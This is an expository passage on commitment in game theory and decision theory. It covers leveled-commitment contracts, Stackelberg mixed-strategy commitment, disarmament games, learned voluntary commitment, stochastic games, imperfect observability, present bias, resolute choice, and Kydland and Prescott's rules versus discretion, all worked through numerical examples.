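The courier may also want a way out of its promise when keeping it would be too costly. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, observe that contracts between automated negotiators were traditionally binding regardless of later events. Under their alternative, either party can withdraw by paying the other a penalty, and the size of the penalty sets the level of commitment.

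In the earlier example, the courier finds work worth 20 on one in nine visits to B and work worth 9 on the others. If it owes the client 12 whenever the parcel doesn't arrive, it delivers on ordinary visits and pays the penalty when the better offer comes. The parcel arrives with probability 0.8, although nobody has specified a probability or asked the courier to randomize. The courier expects to earn 2.9 from its work and pay 2.4 in penalties (including those for trips to C), which leaves 0.5. The client expects 12 from deliveries and 2.4 from penalties, for a total of 14.4. Without a contract, the courier would get 10.1 and the client 3. An advance fee between 9.6 and 11.4 therefore makes both better off, and the courier has sufficient reason to do what it promised.

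A penalty can also make a deal possible where a fully binding contract could not. Suppose the parcel is worth 13 to the client instead of 15. If the contract obliges the courier to deliver on every visit to B, the two together expect 0.9 + 11.7 = 12.6, less than the 13.1 they would get without a contract. If the courier can withdraw by paying a penalty of 12, they expect 2.9 + 10.4 = 13.3, which leaves a gain of 0.2 to share. *Leveled-Commitment Contracting* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2002) shows that penalties can have this effect in general and can raise the expected payoffs of all parties.

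The result holds even though the parties may withdraw less often than they should. If the other party withdraws first, an agent is freed without paying and collects a penalty, so it may wait in the hope that this will happen. Suppose the client can also withdraw for 12, but the courier must decide first. With an offer of 20, the courier gains 8 by withdrawing. If it waits, it gains 32 if the client withdraws, but otherwise it has to deliver and gains nothing. It therefore waits if it thinks the client's chance of withdrawing is above one in four, and it will sometimes deliver a parcel when it should have taken the offer.

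### Committing to a mixture

Game theorists usually study commitment without asking what enforces it. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy. The other, the follower, observes the commitment and chooses its best response. Economists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm used this game in 2006, in which the leader chooses the row, the follower chooses the column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff first:

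| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top gives the leader 1 more than bottom, whatever the follower does. If the two choose at the same time, the leader therefore plays top, the follower plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to bottom, the follower plays right and the leader gets 3.

The leader does even better by committing to choose at random. If it plays top and bottom with equal probability, the follower expects 0.5 from either column. The usual convention is that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, so it plays right and the leader expects 3.5. Without the convention, the leader can play bottom slightly more than half the time, so that the follower prefers right. Either way, the leader commits to bottom just often enough to get the follower to play right, as the courier delivers just often enough to meet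 its promise.

The leader can find its best mixture by solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions. To make the follower play right, the leader must play bottom with probability at least 1/2, and the best such mixture earns it 3.5. Making the follower play left requires playing bottom with probability at most 1/2, and the leader then does best by always playing top, which earns 2. It therefore chooses the mixture that earns 3.5.

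*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy gets at least as much as it would in the equilibria of the simultaneous game. This guarantee can fail if the leader must commit to a single move. In rock, paper, scissors, such a leader would always lose, but a leader who commits to an equal mixture loses nothing by announcing it.

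### Committing to a set of strategies

The leader doesn't have to fix its strategy completely. Suppose it commits only to playing bottom with probability at least 1/2 + ε, for some small ε, and is otherwise free. This committed set includes every mixture from there up to always playing bottom. Since top pays the leader 1 more in either column, it will play bottom no more often than it must. The follower can work this out, so it plays right, and the leader expects

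(1/2 − ε) × 4 + (1/2 + ε) × 3 = 3.5 − ε.

The commitment gives the leader almost the same payoff as committing to the best single strategy, with the difference due to the small margin ε that makes right strictly better for the follower. It works because the follower can predict what the leader will choose within the set. If the leader instead committed to play bottom with probability at least 0.4, the follower would expect exactly 0.4 and play left, and the leader would get 1.6, less than the 2 it gets without a commitment.

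In a game like this one, committing to a set of strategies can't beat committing to the best single strategy. The leader could have committed directly to whichever strategy it ends up playing, and the follower would have had the same reason to respond as it did. The set becomes more valuable when the leader will learn something before it acts. Suppose top's payoff is 2 higher than bottom's on half of all days and equal to it on the rest, and only the leader can tell the days apart. A leader that has committed to an even mixture regardless of the day still expects 3.5. A leader that has committed only to the set can play bottom on the days when the payoffs are equal, and on just enough of the other days to bring bottom's overall probability to 1/2 + ε. It then expects 4 − 2ε. The follower faces the same probabilities in both cases. The courier had the same advantage when it could choose which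 offers to accept.

### Taking turns to disarm

Both players can commit, and they can do so in stages. Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, study players who take turns ruling out some of their own strategies, until one of them rules out nothing and they play whatever game remains. Countries disarm in stages so that neither is ever too exposed, and companies may do the same with patents that they could use against each other. One of Deng and Conitzer's examples is a prisoner's dilemma with an extra, painful option. The game is the same for both players, so the table gives only one player's payoff for each pair of choices:

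| Own choice | If the other cooperates | If the other defects | If the other chooses the painful option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Painful option | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting is best for each player whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. A commitment by only one player doesn't help, because the other would still defect. But suppose the first player gives up defecting. If the second player can still defect, it will, the first player will respond with the painful option, and both will get 0.5. If the second player also gives up defecting, cooperating becomes best for both, and each gets 3. The second player will therefore do so, which makes it safe for the first player to commit first.

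The painful option makes this possible, even though nobody uses it. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player that has given up defecting can only cooperate, so the other player defects and gets 4. A player that gives up defecting first therefore needs to keep some way of responding if the other doesn't do the same.

Deng and Conitzer give an exact condition for when a sequence of steps can lead to a chosen outcome. At each step, the player whose turn it is must expect at least as much from the final outcome as it could guarantee itself by stopping there, because the other player can hold it to that amount if it stops. One can check a given sequence quickly, but deciding whether a suitable sequence exists is NP-complete, even with only three rounds. With one or two rounds the problem is easy, because each player must remove all the strategies it needs to in a single turn.

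The players can reach many more outcomes if they can limit how often they use a strategy instead of giving it up entirely. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, suppose the players take turns, each halving the maximum probability with which it may defect. After each step, the process ends with probability 0.1, and if it ends, the players play the game under their current limits. With the payoffs in the table (leaving out the painful option), reducing a player's probability of defecting by 0.1 lowers that player's expected payoff by 0.1 and raises the other player's by 0.3.

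Suppose the first player has gone from 1 to 0.5 and the second has to decide whether to do the same. Doing so lowers the second player's payoff by 0.5. There is a 90% chance that the process continues, in which case the first player goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and the second player gains 0.75. The expected gain is therefore 0.675, which exceeds the loss of 0.5. The proportions are the same at every later step, so neither player wants to stop. The ending has to be random, because a player that knew it was taking the last step would get nothing in return.

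Deng and Conitzer prove that gradual limits of this kind can give the two players any payoffs that the game allows, as long as each gets more than it could guarantee itself at the start. The process may never finish, but the players can get within any fixed distance of the target payoffs, and the number of rounds this takes grows only in proportion to the accuracy they want. The target need not be full cooperation. For example, if a lone defector gets 12 instead of 4, the players do better to stop when each may still defect half the time, because each then expects 4 instead of the 3 it would get from full cooperation.

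An upper limit on the probability of defecting is the same kind of commitment as the courier's, which allows its own work on at most one in nine visits to B. Deng and Conitzer suggest some ways to enforce such a limit. A player might arrange things so that it can't use a strategy in cloudy weather. If it is cloudy 30% of the time, the player can use the strategy at most 70% of the time. The probabilities may also stand for shares of a budget or an army, which are easier to limit. *Disarmament Games With Resource* develops this last idea. A country that scraps a ship gives up every strategy that uses the ship, so players in the model remove resources instead of single strategies. As when players remove single strategies, finding a way to disarm is NP-complete in several versions of the problem, but players who can remove fractions of a resource can reach all desirable outcomes.

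### Agents that learn to commit

Someone has to work out the right sequence of steps before players can disarm. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, let software agents learn by trial and error what to commit to. At each time step in their games, the agents go through three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
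3. If every agent commits, they all carry out their proposals. If any agent refuses, each chooses its action freely.

If commitments bind only when every agent commits, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma can commit to cooperating without the risk of being the only one to do so, and mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium. (Programs can achieve the same by making their commitments depend on each other's commitments or source code.) Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so Zhu and colleagues also tested a version in which training penalizes an agent for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than if they had all acted independently. Each agent adjusts its proposals partly by estimating how they will affect the others' willingness to commit.

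The agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. When they hadn't all committed, their probability of cooperating fell to zero. Agents that learned independently ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments. In a ten-player game where each player could contribute to a common fund, the agents that could commit accepted more than 99% of the joint proposals.

Another game shows why it can help to commit for longer. In each round, one player can gain 2 by making the other lose 1, so no agreement about a single round benefits both. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once took turns, and each had a net gain of 1 after every two rounds.

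The environment in these experiments enforces every joint commitment, so the agents learn which promises to make but never face the courier's choice at B. They can also commit only to definite actions, because Zhu and colleagues leave promises about random policies for later work. An agent could not, for example, promise delivery with probability 0.8.

### Games with many moves

When a game lasts for several steps, the leader commits to a policy, and the follower plans its own policy in response. The standard model is a stochastic game, a Markov decision process in which the actions of two or more players together determine the rewards and the next state.

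The leader in a discounted stochastic game may need to remember what the follower did. Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, published a proof that it need not, then withdrew the proof in a corrected version after Vincent Conitzer supplied a counterexample. In the counterexample, the follower moves first and can take a small reward that causes the leader an enormous loss. At the next step, the leader can punish the follower heavily or do nothing, and neither choice affects the leader's own reward. The game reaches the same state whatever the follower did, so a leader without memory must punish with the same probability in either case, and the follower takes the reward. A leader with memory can deter the follower by committing to punish it only if it took the reward. Because the loss the follower can cause may be made arbitrarily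 large, there is no limit to how much the leader can lose by having no memory.

A lone provider with a known model does just as well without remembering the past, but a leader needs to remember what the follower did, because punishment deters the follower only if it comes after the action it is meant to deter. The modeller can remove the need for memory by recording the follower's action in the state, but the number of states then grows with how much the leader might have to remember. Vorobeychik and Singh found that teams, whose members share the same rewards, are an exception because they can do as well as possible with policies that use neither memory nor randomization.

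*Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed et al., 2012) shows that finding the best policy to commit to is NP-hard for a leader that has no memory or remembers a fixed number of steps. It is also NP-hard for a leader with unlimited memory, unless the leader can send signals to the follower. The proof for unlimited memory without signals uses the knapsack problem. The leader can threaten punishments to make the follower accept various losses, each of which brings the leader some gain. But the follower can refuse to play, so the total loss can't exceed what it will tolerate. The leader has to find the most valuable set of threats within that limit.

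Signals can help the leader as well as making the calculation easier. In one of Letchford and colleagues' examples, the follower can stop at once and get 1, or continue to a second stage. There, the players have to match their choices:

- If the leader plays up and the follower plays left, the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 0.1.
- If the leader plays down and the follower plays right, the leader gets nothing and the follower gets 2.
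- If they fail to match, both get nothing.

Without signals, the follower would play left only if the leader played up at least 95% of the time. It would then expect no more than 0.1 from continuing, so it would stop. If the leader played up less often, the follower would either continue and play right or stop at once. The leader gets nothing in all these cases. The leader can do better by committing to play up with probability 0.4 and down with probability 0.6, and to tell the follower which it has chosen once they reach the second stage. The follower then expects 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.24 from continuing, so it continues, and the leader expects 0.8. The leader has to wait until the second stage to send the message, because the follower would stop if it learned beforehand that the leader would play up.

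Letchford and colleagues could approximate the best policy for a leader who can send signals and has unlimited memory, but left open how hard it is to find that policy exactly. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds a best commitment with signals in two-player games where the players take turns, in time polynomial in the size of the game.

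Simpler policies are enough in some games. *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* identifies classes in which the leader has a best memoryless policy that ordinary planning methods can find, such as games where the follower considers only its immediate reward. But Bahmani, Paul and colleagues show in *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* that players who discount the future at sufficiently different rates may need both memory and randomization.

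### What the follower can see

The follower in these games observes the leader's commitment perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if it observes the leader's choice with a small chance of error, and found that the advantage of moving first disappears. Huck and Müller tested this with a game in which a leader and a follower each choose S or C:

| Leader's choice | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
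|---|---|---|
| S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower wants to match the leader, so if it sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader should choose S and get 4.80. This changes if the follower sees the wrong choice one time in a hundred. A follower already certain that the leader will choose S should treat any sight of C as an error and choose S anyway. The leader could then switch to C and get 6.40, so the follower's certainty would be mistaken. The only equilibrium without randomization is for both to choose C, which gives the leader 3.20, the same as if the follower could see nothing.

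Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which the players randomize. In one such equilibrium of Huck and Müller's game, the leader chooses S with probability 0.99. When the follower sees C, it is equally likely that the leader chose C and that the follower misread S. Either response gives the follower an expected payoff of 2.80, so it is willing to choose S just under half the time. This lowers the leader's payoff from C enough to keep the leader indifferent between S and C. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation.

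Huck and Müller had 20 pairs of students play each version for five rounds, with new partners each time. The table gives the number of leaders who chose S:

| Chance of error | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

With a 10% chance of error, most leaders began with C, as Bagwell's argument suggests, but they moved towards S as they gained experience. Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players behave as van Damme and Hurkens predict. The decline in the first row is harder to explain. Huck and Müller suspect that players without errors to think about got bored and tried something different.

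Commitment can lose its value if observing the leader's action slightly reduces the follower's payoff, just as it can if the observation has a small chance of error. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a tiny reduction makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower couldn't observe the action at all. A follower that is sure what the leader will do has no reason to observe it, and the leader then has no reason to keep its commitment because nobody is watching. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than perfectly rational and sometimes choose actions that are slightly worse than the best one.

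### What a reputation can cover

Bagwell's follower observes a single choice once, but someone who watches for a long time can learn how often the leader takes each action. This is the usual justification for assuming that security forces can commit to random patrols, since attackers can watch for weeks, learn the pattern of the patrols and respond to it. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) reports that security forces have used methods based on this model since 2007 to protect airports, assign air marshals to flights, patrol ports, inspect fares and deter poachers.

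Conitzer points out that a reputation covers only what others can observe. In the example, the leader has four actions and the follower has two:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the leader plays a, the follower plays B, and the leader gets 2. With full commitment, the leader plays a and b with equal probability, the follower plays A, and the leader gets 6.5. But if outsiders can't tell a from b, or c from d, a leader that claims to mix a and b can play a every time without anyone noticing. It would do so, because a always gives it a higher payoff than b.

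The leader can still get an expected payoff of 3.5, which is more than 2, by mixing a and d equally while the follower mixes A and B equally. This payoff is between the values with no commitment and with full commitment. The leader would rather play a than d, but outsiders would notice if it played d less often. It could replace d with c unnoticed, but c and d give it the same payoff against this follower. Finding the best such arrangement is NP-hard in general, even if no more than two actions look alike.

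The courier's client is in a similar position. Over many trips, it can learn how often parcels arrive, but not why some are missing. This lets it check a promise to deliver with probability 0.8, but to check a promise to deliver whenever the trip leads to B, it must also know how often trips lead to B. If four parcels in five arrive, the courier may be delivering every time it reaches B on a road that leads there 80% of the time, or eight times in nine on a road that leads there 90% of the time.

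### Checking a randomized promise

Even the promise to deliver with probability 0.8 takes a long time to check. A faithful courier fails one time in five. Two failures in a row are only weak evidence that the courier broke its promise, since a faithful courier would fail on both trips with probability 0.04. For three in a row the probability is 0.008, so a client that dismisses the courier after three would usually have good reason for suspicion. But a faithful courier will also eventually fail three times in a row, after 155 trips on average.

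A courier that knows the rule can also exploit it. It can do its own work on two trips and try to deliver on the third, which keeps it employed until a third trip happens to lead to C. The client then receives fewer than one parcel in three. Counting all the failures avoids this but needs much more evidence. To tell a faithful courier from one that delivers with probability 0.7, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case, the client needs to observe about 200 trips. By then, the unfaithful courier has gained about 180 from the extra work.

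The same difficulty makes reputation a weaker remedy. In the arrangement with a fee of 10 a trip, the client dismissed the courier only if it had reached B and hadn't delivered. If the client sees only whether the parcel comes, it must dismiss the courier after any missing parcel, or the courier could always blame the road. The courier then has less to lose by breaking its word, because it may lose the client's business anyway. It keeps its word only if the chance of another trip is at least 0.9, compared with 0.83 before. One trip in ten also ends the arrangement through no fault of the courier. Even if the client knows this, it can't forgive the failure, because the courier would then have no reason to deliver next time.

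The client can check the courier's commitment more quickly if someone else makes the random choices and later reveals them. Conitzer considers a trusted mediator that draws a random instruction, sends it privately to the leader, and publishes it after the leader has acted. For the courier, the mediator would require delivery on eight trips in nine and let the courier choose on the others. A faithful courier then fails on only one in ten of the trips where delivery was required, and the client can ignore the trips where the courier was free to choose. The test that took 200 trips now takes about 120. If the client could also find out whether each trip had led to B, a single missing parcel could prove that the courier had broken its commitment.

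## Commitments to one's own later self

Even a lone agent can gain by removing some of its own options if its preferences or incentives will be different when it acts. Suppose a task would lower an agent's utility by 3 tomorrow and raise it by 4 the day after. The agent gives full weight to today and half weight to everything later, a pattern that economists call present bias. Today the task is worth 0.5 × (−3 + 4) = 0.5, so the agent plans to do it. Tomorrow the loss will be immediate and the gain still a day away, so the task will be worth −3 + 0.5 × 4 = −1 and the agent will drop it.

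A plan like this is time-inconsistent. It was the best one when the agent made it, but the agent later prefers to abandon it even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Shefrin (2025) gives the examples of procrastination and the habit of planning which risks to accept and then changing one's mind as events unfold.

An agent that changes its plan because it has learned something is not inconsistent. A courier that hears a bridge is closed has a new reason to take another road, whereas the present-biased agent knew from the start exactly what tomorrow would be like. A plan is also not inconsistent just because a constraint requires something different at a later state. In Haviv's example, the agent's plan seemed wrong at y until Chong and colleagues adjusted the limit. No such adjustment makes the present-biased agent want to do the task when tomorrow comes.

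### Impatience and inconsistency

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who is free to reconsider a plan will stick to it. The answer depends on why the person gives different weights to different dates. Someone may care especially about drinking champagne next 26 September because it is their birthday, and this weight won't change as the date approaches. If they care less about the champagne because it is a long way off, the weight will change as the date gets nearer.

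Strotz showed that if weights depend on distance in time, an agent will keep to all its plans only if the weights fall at a constant rate, so that something t days away has weight kᵗ for some fixed k. The ratio between the weights of two dates a day apart is then the same whenever the agent compares them. For example, if the weights halve each day, the task is worth −1.5 + 1 = −0.5 when judged today and −3 + 2 = −1 when judged tomorrow. This agent is more impatient than the present-biased one, but it never plans to do the task, so it has no plan to abandon. The present-biased agent today gives tomorrow and the day after equal weight, but when tomorrow arrives, it gives that day twice the weight of the next.

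According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), experiments suggest that people and other animals often discount future rewards inconsistently. They prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are far off, but switch when the smaller one is close.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Suppose the agent can also pay a helper 1.8 today to do the task. The reward still comes the day after tomorrow, so hiring the helper is worth −1.8 + 0.5 × 4 = 0.2. What the agent ends up with depends on how it chooses:

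| Agent | Today | Tomorrow | Value judged today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to do the task itself | Drops it | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Hires the helper | Has nothing to do | 0.2 |
| Resolute | Plans to do the task itself | Does it | 0.5 |

A naive agent assumes that it will follow whichever plan looks best now. If it drops a planned task that is still available, it will plan again to do it the next day, and so on indefinitely. Strotz calls this the "mañana effect".

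A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and chooses only among plans it will actually follow. Strotz calls this consistent planning. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes Robert Pollak's 1968 version, which amounts to Selten's test with the agent's later self as the other player. Peter Hammond's 1976 example of a potential addict has the same structure as the task. The person would most like to try a drug and then stop. A naive person tries it and becomes addicted, while a sophisticated one never starts.

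A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best today and keeps to it because it adopted it. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea in a book published in 1990. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, sets out three conditions from the book that seem reasonable for any planner:

- **Dynamic consistency:** if a plan is acceptable when the agent adopts it, the rest of the plan is still acceptable later.
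- **Coincidence of forms:** the agent aims for the same outcome whether it can settle everything in one choice or has to make several.
- **Separability:** the rest of a plan is acceptable only if an agent that started from that point, with no history, would accept it.

An agent whose preferences shift cannot meet all of these conditions. The naive agent violates dynamic consistency because it adopts a plan whose second half it will reject. The sophisticated agent violates the coincidence of forms. It would do the task itself if it could settle the matter today, but it hires the helper because it has to choose again tomorrow. The resolute agent gives up separability, the assumption that makes it possible to plan backward from the end.

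The sophisticated agent could also bind itself by giving a friend a deposit of slightly more than 1, which the friend will keep if the agent drops the task. The agent will then do the task tomorrow, get its deposit back, and gain the full 0.5, as the resolute agent does. Strotz found many such devices, from savings clubs with poor returns to joining the army. He himself chose to receive a nine-month salary in twelve monthly payments despite the lost interest. People also prefer commitments that don't begin at once, as present bias would predict. For example, the US Army used to offer volunteers leave starting on the day they enlisted.

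### The argument for resolute choice

If an agent can be resolute, it doesn't need a helper or a deposit. Whether it would be rational to do the task tomorrow is more controversial. The argument that it would be goes as follows:

1. A way of making decisions is rational if an agent that uses it can expect to achieve its aims at least as well as it would in any other way.
2. An agent that keeps to its best plan does better than one that drifts, or one that considers only plans it would follow anyway.
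3. The agent is able to keep to the plan.
4. Therefore resolute choice is rational.
5. If a way of making decisions is rational, so are the actions it recommends.
6. Therefore it is rational to do the task tomorrow, even though the agent will then prefer not to.

McClennen (1993) supports the second premise in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, arguing that people who treat rules as mere advice have to settle for a second-best outcome. Gauthier (1994) defends the third premise in *Assure and Threaten*, arguing that a rational person chooses among possible actions on the basis of reasons, and that having a reason against an action doesn't make it impossible.

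The main objection is that a past decision gives the agent no new reason to act now. Tomorrow, the task will bring a loss of 3, then a gain of 4 a day later, whether or not the agent planned to do it. If those facts don't justify the task to an agent with no plan, it is hard to see how remembering a plan could. Derek Parfit attacked the fifth premise, arguing from examples that it is not always rational to act on a disposition that was rational to acquire, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Practical Rationality and Preference*.

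Gauthier replies with a story about two farmers, one who needs help with the harvest next week and one who needs it a week later. The first farmer is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by returning the help, but the neighbour will help only if sincerely assured of help in return. A farmer who always does whatever will be best from that moment on can't sincerely give that assurance, so both harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating by all their effects, including the assurances they make possible, rather than judge each action separately. The objector can consistently say that rational people do worse here, but Gauthier sees no reason to accept an account of rationality that defeats the agent's own aims when another is available.

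Gauthier thinks an agent should keep a commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had made no commitment. He had once defended carrying out every plan that was reasonable when it was made, but an agent that did so could knowingly continue towards disaster. If the client has paid the courier 10 in advance, a courier that delivers from B has 10 instead of the 9 it would have earned there without the arrangement, so it should deliver. If it finds work worth 20, it may break its promise under the test for a single promise. But Gauthier also applies the test to policies. With such offers on one visit in nine, a policy of always keeping the promise earns the courier 10.9 per trip, compared with 10.1 without the client. If the courier makes at least 13 other trips with average luck, the policy makes up for the 10 it loses by turning down the work worth 20, so it should deliver even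 on that trip.

The courier's preferences stay the same, and only its incentives change once it has the client's money. The present-biased agent is harder to defend on Gauthier's terms. Tomorrow, it will value doing the task at −1 and having made no plan at 0. Keeping to the plan passes the test only if today's weights count and tomorrow's don't. Verbeek raises this problem against the whole argument. The second premise assumes that one outcome is best, but an agent with unstable preferences may judge different outcomes best at different times. Strotz drew a similar conclusion, comparing a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling the same estate.

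McClennen defends resolute choice only where the earlier and later selves can both accept the result. Piper illustrates this in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* with Irene, who wants to diet but knows her resolve will weaken, so she could have her dentist wire her jaw shut.

| | Stick to the diet | Wire the jaw shut | Abandon the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene beforehand | 5 | 4 | 1 |
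| Irene later | 3 | 1 | 5 |

If Irene would otherwise have her jaw wired, she is better off at both times simply sticking to the diet. This explains why both selves would welcome her being resolute, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Once she is hungry and her jaw is free, abandoning the diet gives her 5 instead of 3. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief may motivate her to stick to it. If they do, they have changed what she wants, and she no longer has to act against her preferences.

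*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* uses the same idea to explain the apparent duty to follow through. People care about the story others can tell about their conduct over time, so keeping to a plan may be best given what they care about now. An agent that would feel more than 1 unit worse for abandoning the task has an ordinary reason to carry it out, which an agent without such feelings lacks.

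The philosopher Michael Bratman replies that a planner should consider how things will look when the plan is complete, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On the day after tomorrow, the agent will have either a reward of 4 for a past effort of 3, or nothing. If it gives the past effort no more than full weight, it will be glad if it did the task and will regret it if it didn't. Today's agent also favors doing the task, and only tomorrow's agent would rather drop it. This gives tomorrow's agent a reason to do the task that doesn't depend on having already decided to do it, although an agent that cares only half as much about the next day may not care much about its regrets either.

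The argument is therefore strongest when only the agent's incentives change, because the agent can then judge the whole course of action by a single set of preferences. If the agent's preferences change, the argument needs a further reason to favor the earlier ones.

### Rules and discretion

Kydland and Prescott found that governments' incentives change even when their aims stay the same. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain but would protect any that people built there. If people knew the government would never build dams, they would build elsewhere. But they expect it to do what is best once the houses exist, so they build on the plain and the government builds the dams. Similarly, once somebody has invented a product, the public does best if anyone may copy it, but a government that cancelled patents for this reason would discourage future inventors.

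Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, at each time, it is the best choice given past events and given that later choices will be made the same way. A sophisticated planner would choose such a policy, but it is usually not the best one judged from the start. Bellman's method goes wrong here because it takes past decisions as given, when those decisions depended on what people expected the government to do now. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, emphasizes that the problem doesn't require conflicting interests, since it arises even in a society of identical households.

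The best-known example concerns inflation. In the model that Kydland and Prescott use, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5% and

u = 5 + 0.5(xᵉ − x),

where u is unemployment, x is inflation and xᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages and prices. Kydland and Prescott don't specify how much society dislikes each problem. For illustration, let the loss be x² + 8u, which the government wants to keep as small as possible. With expectations already fixed, an extra point of inflation saves 4 by reducing unemployment and adds about 2x directly, so the government chooses x = 2 whatever people expected.

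| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule of zero inflation, which people believe | 0 | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| The government breaks the rule by surprise | 0 | 2 | 4 | 36 |
| Discretion, which people foresee | 2 | 2 | 5 | 44 |
| Zero inflation when people expected 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 48 |

The surprise would reduce the loss to 36, but people who understand the government's incentives won't be surprised. They expect inflation of 2%, and the government's best choice is then to produce it. Discretion therefore leads to 2 points more inflation than the rule, with no reduction in unemployment. The government can't fix this by choosing zero inflation once people expect 2%, because that would raise unemployment to 6%, so it has to convince people beforehand that inflation will be zero.

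Kydland and Prescott conclude that policymakers should follow rules, even if they are wise, well informed and well meaning. The rules should be simple, so that everyone can see when policymakers break them. This result depends on people predicting policy reasonably well. If they formed their expectations only from past inflation, the government could surprise them for a while, but Kydland and Prescott argue that even partial foresight is enough to cause problems. In one of their simulations, a government repeatedly adjusted an investment tax credit to suit firms' latest behaviour, firms responded to each new policy, and the economy's swings grew larger. They also admit that their models are far from a tested theory of economic fluctuations, and count this as another reason against active intervention.

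### What flexibility is worth

Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often, and suggested that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the task will cost 9 tomorrow instead of 3, perhaps because the agent falls ill. Committing to do it regardless is now worth

0.8 × 0.5(−3 + 4) + 0.2 × 0.5(−9 + 4) = −0.1,

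which is worse than making no commitment. Committing to do the task unless it costs 9 is worth 0.4. If nobody can check the cost, a deposit of 1.1 works nearly as well. The agent does the task when it costs 3 and forfeits the deposit when it costs 9, for an expected value of 0.29.

A government needs similar latitude. Suppose a crisis occurs one year in five and raises the harm done by each point of unemployment from 8 to 28, and people form their expectations before they know whether a crisis will occur. Average unemployment is 5% under every policy, but its timing now matters because lowering it by a point does more good in a crisis than in an ordinary year.

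| Policy | Inflation in ordinary years | Inflation in crises | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 2 | 7 | 65.0 |
| Zero inflation always | 0 | 0 | 60.0 |
| Zero in ordinary years, discretion in crises | 0 | 7 | 58.6 |
| Zero in ordinary years, at most 4 in crises | 0 | 4 | 56.8 |
| At most 4 in any year | 2 | 4 | 63.2 |

The best policy here leaves the government some choice in a crisis but limits how far it can go. Without the limit, the government would choose 7, ignoring how its choice affects what people expect in every year. If the government can declare a crisis whenever it likes (last row), it uses the exception in ordinary years too, and the result is worse than a rule of zero inflation. A set of permitted policies therefore does better than a single rule when the agent will learn something relevant before it acts, provided the set excludes the choices the agent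 would be tempted to make for the wrong reasons. If nobody can tell a real exception from an excuse, a simple rule may be better.

Limiting only the number of exceptions can also be a mistake. The courier with ρ = 0.8 saved its permitted failures for the best offers because its preferences were stable. Suppose instead that the present-biased agent faces the task on two successive days and may skip it once. Each day there is a 20% chance that the task will cost 9. On the first day it costs 3. Doing it then is worth −1 to the agent, which knows that it would skip the task the next day whatever the cost. Skipping it on the first day is worth −0.1, because the agent must then do the task the next day. The agent therefore uses its exception at once, although beforehand it would have wanted to save it for a day when the task cost 9.

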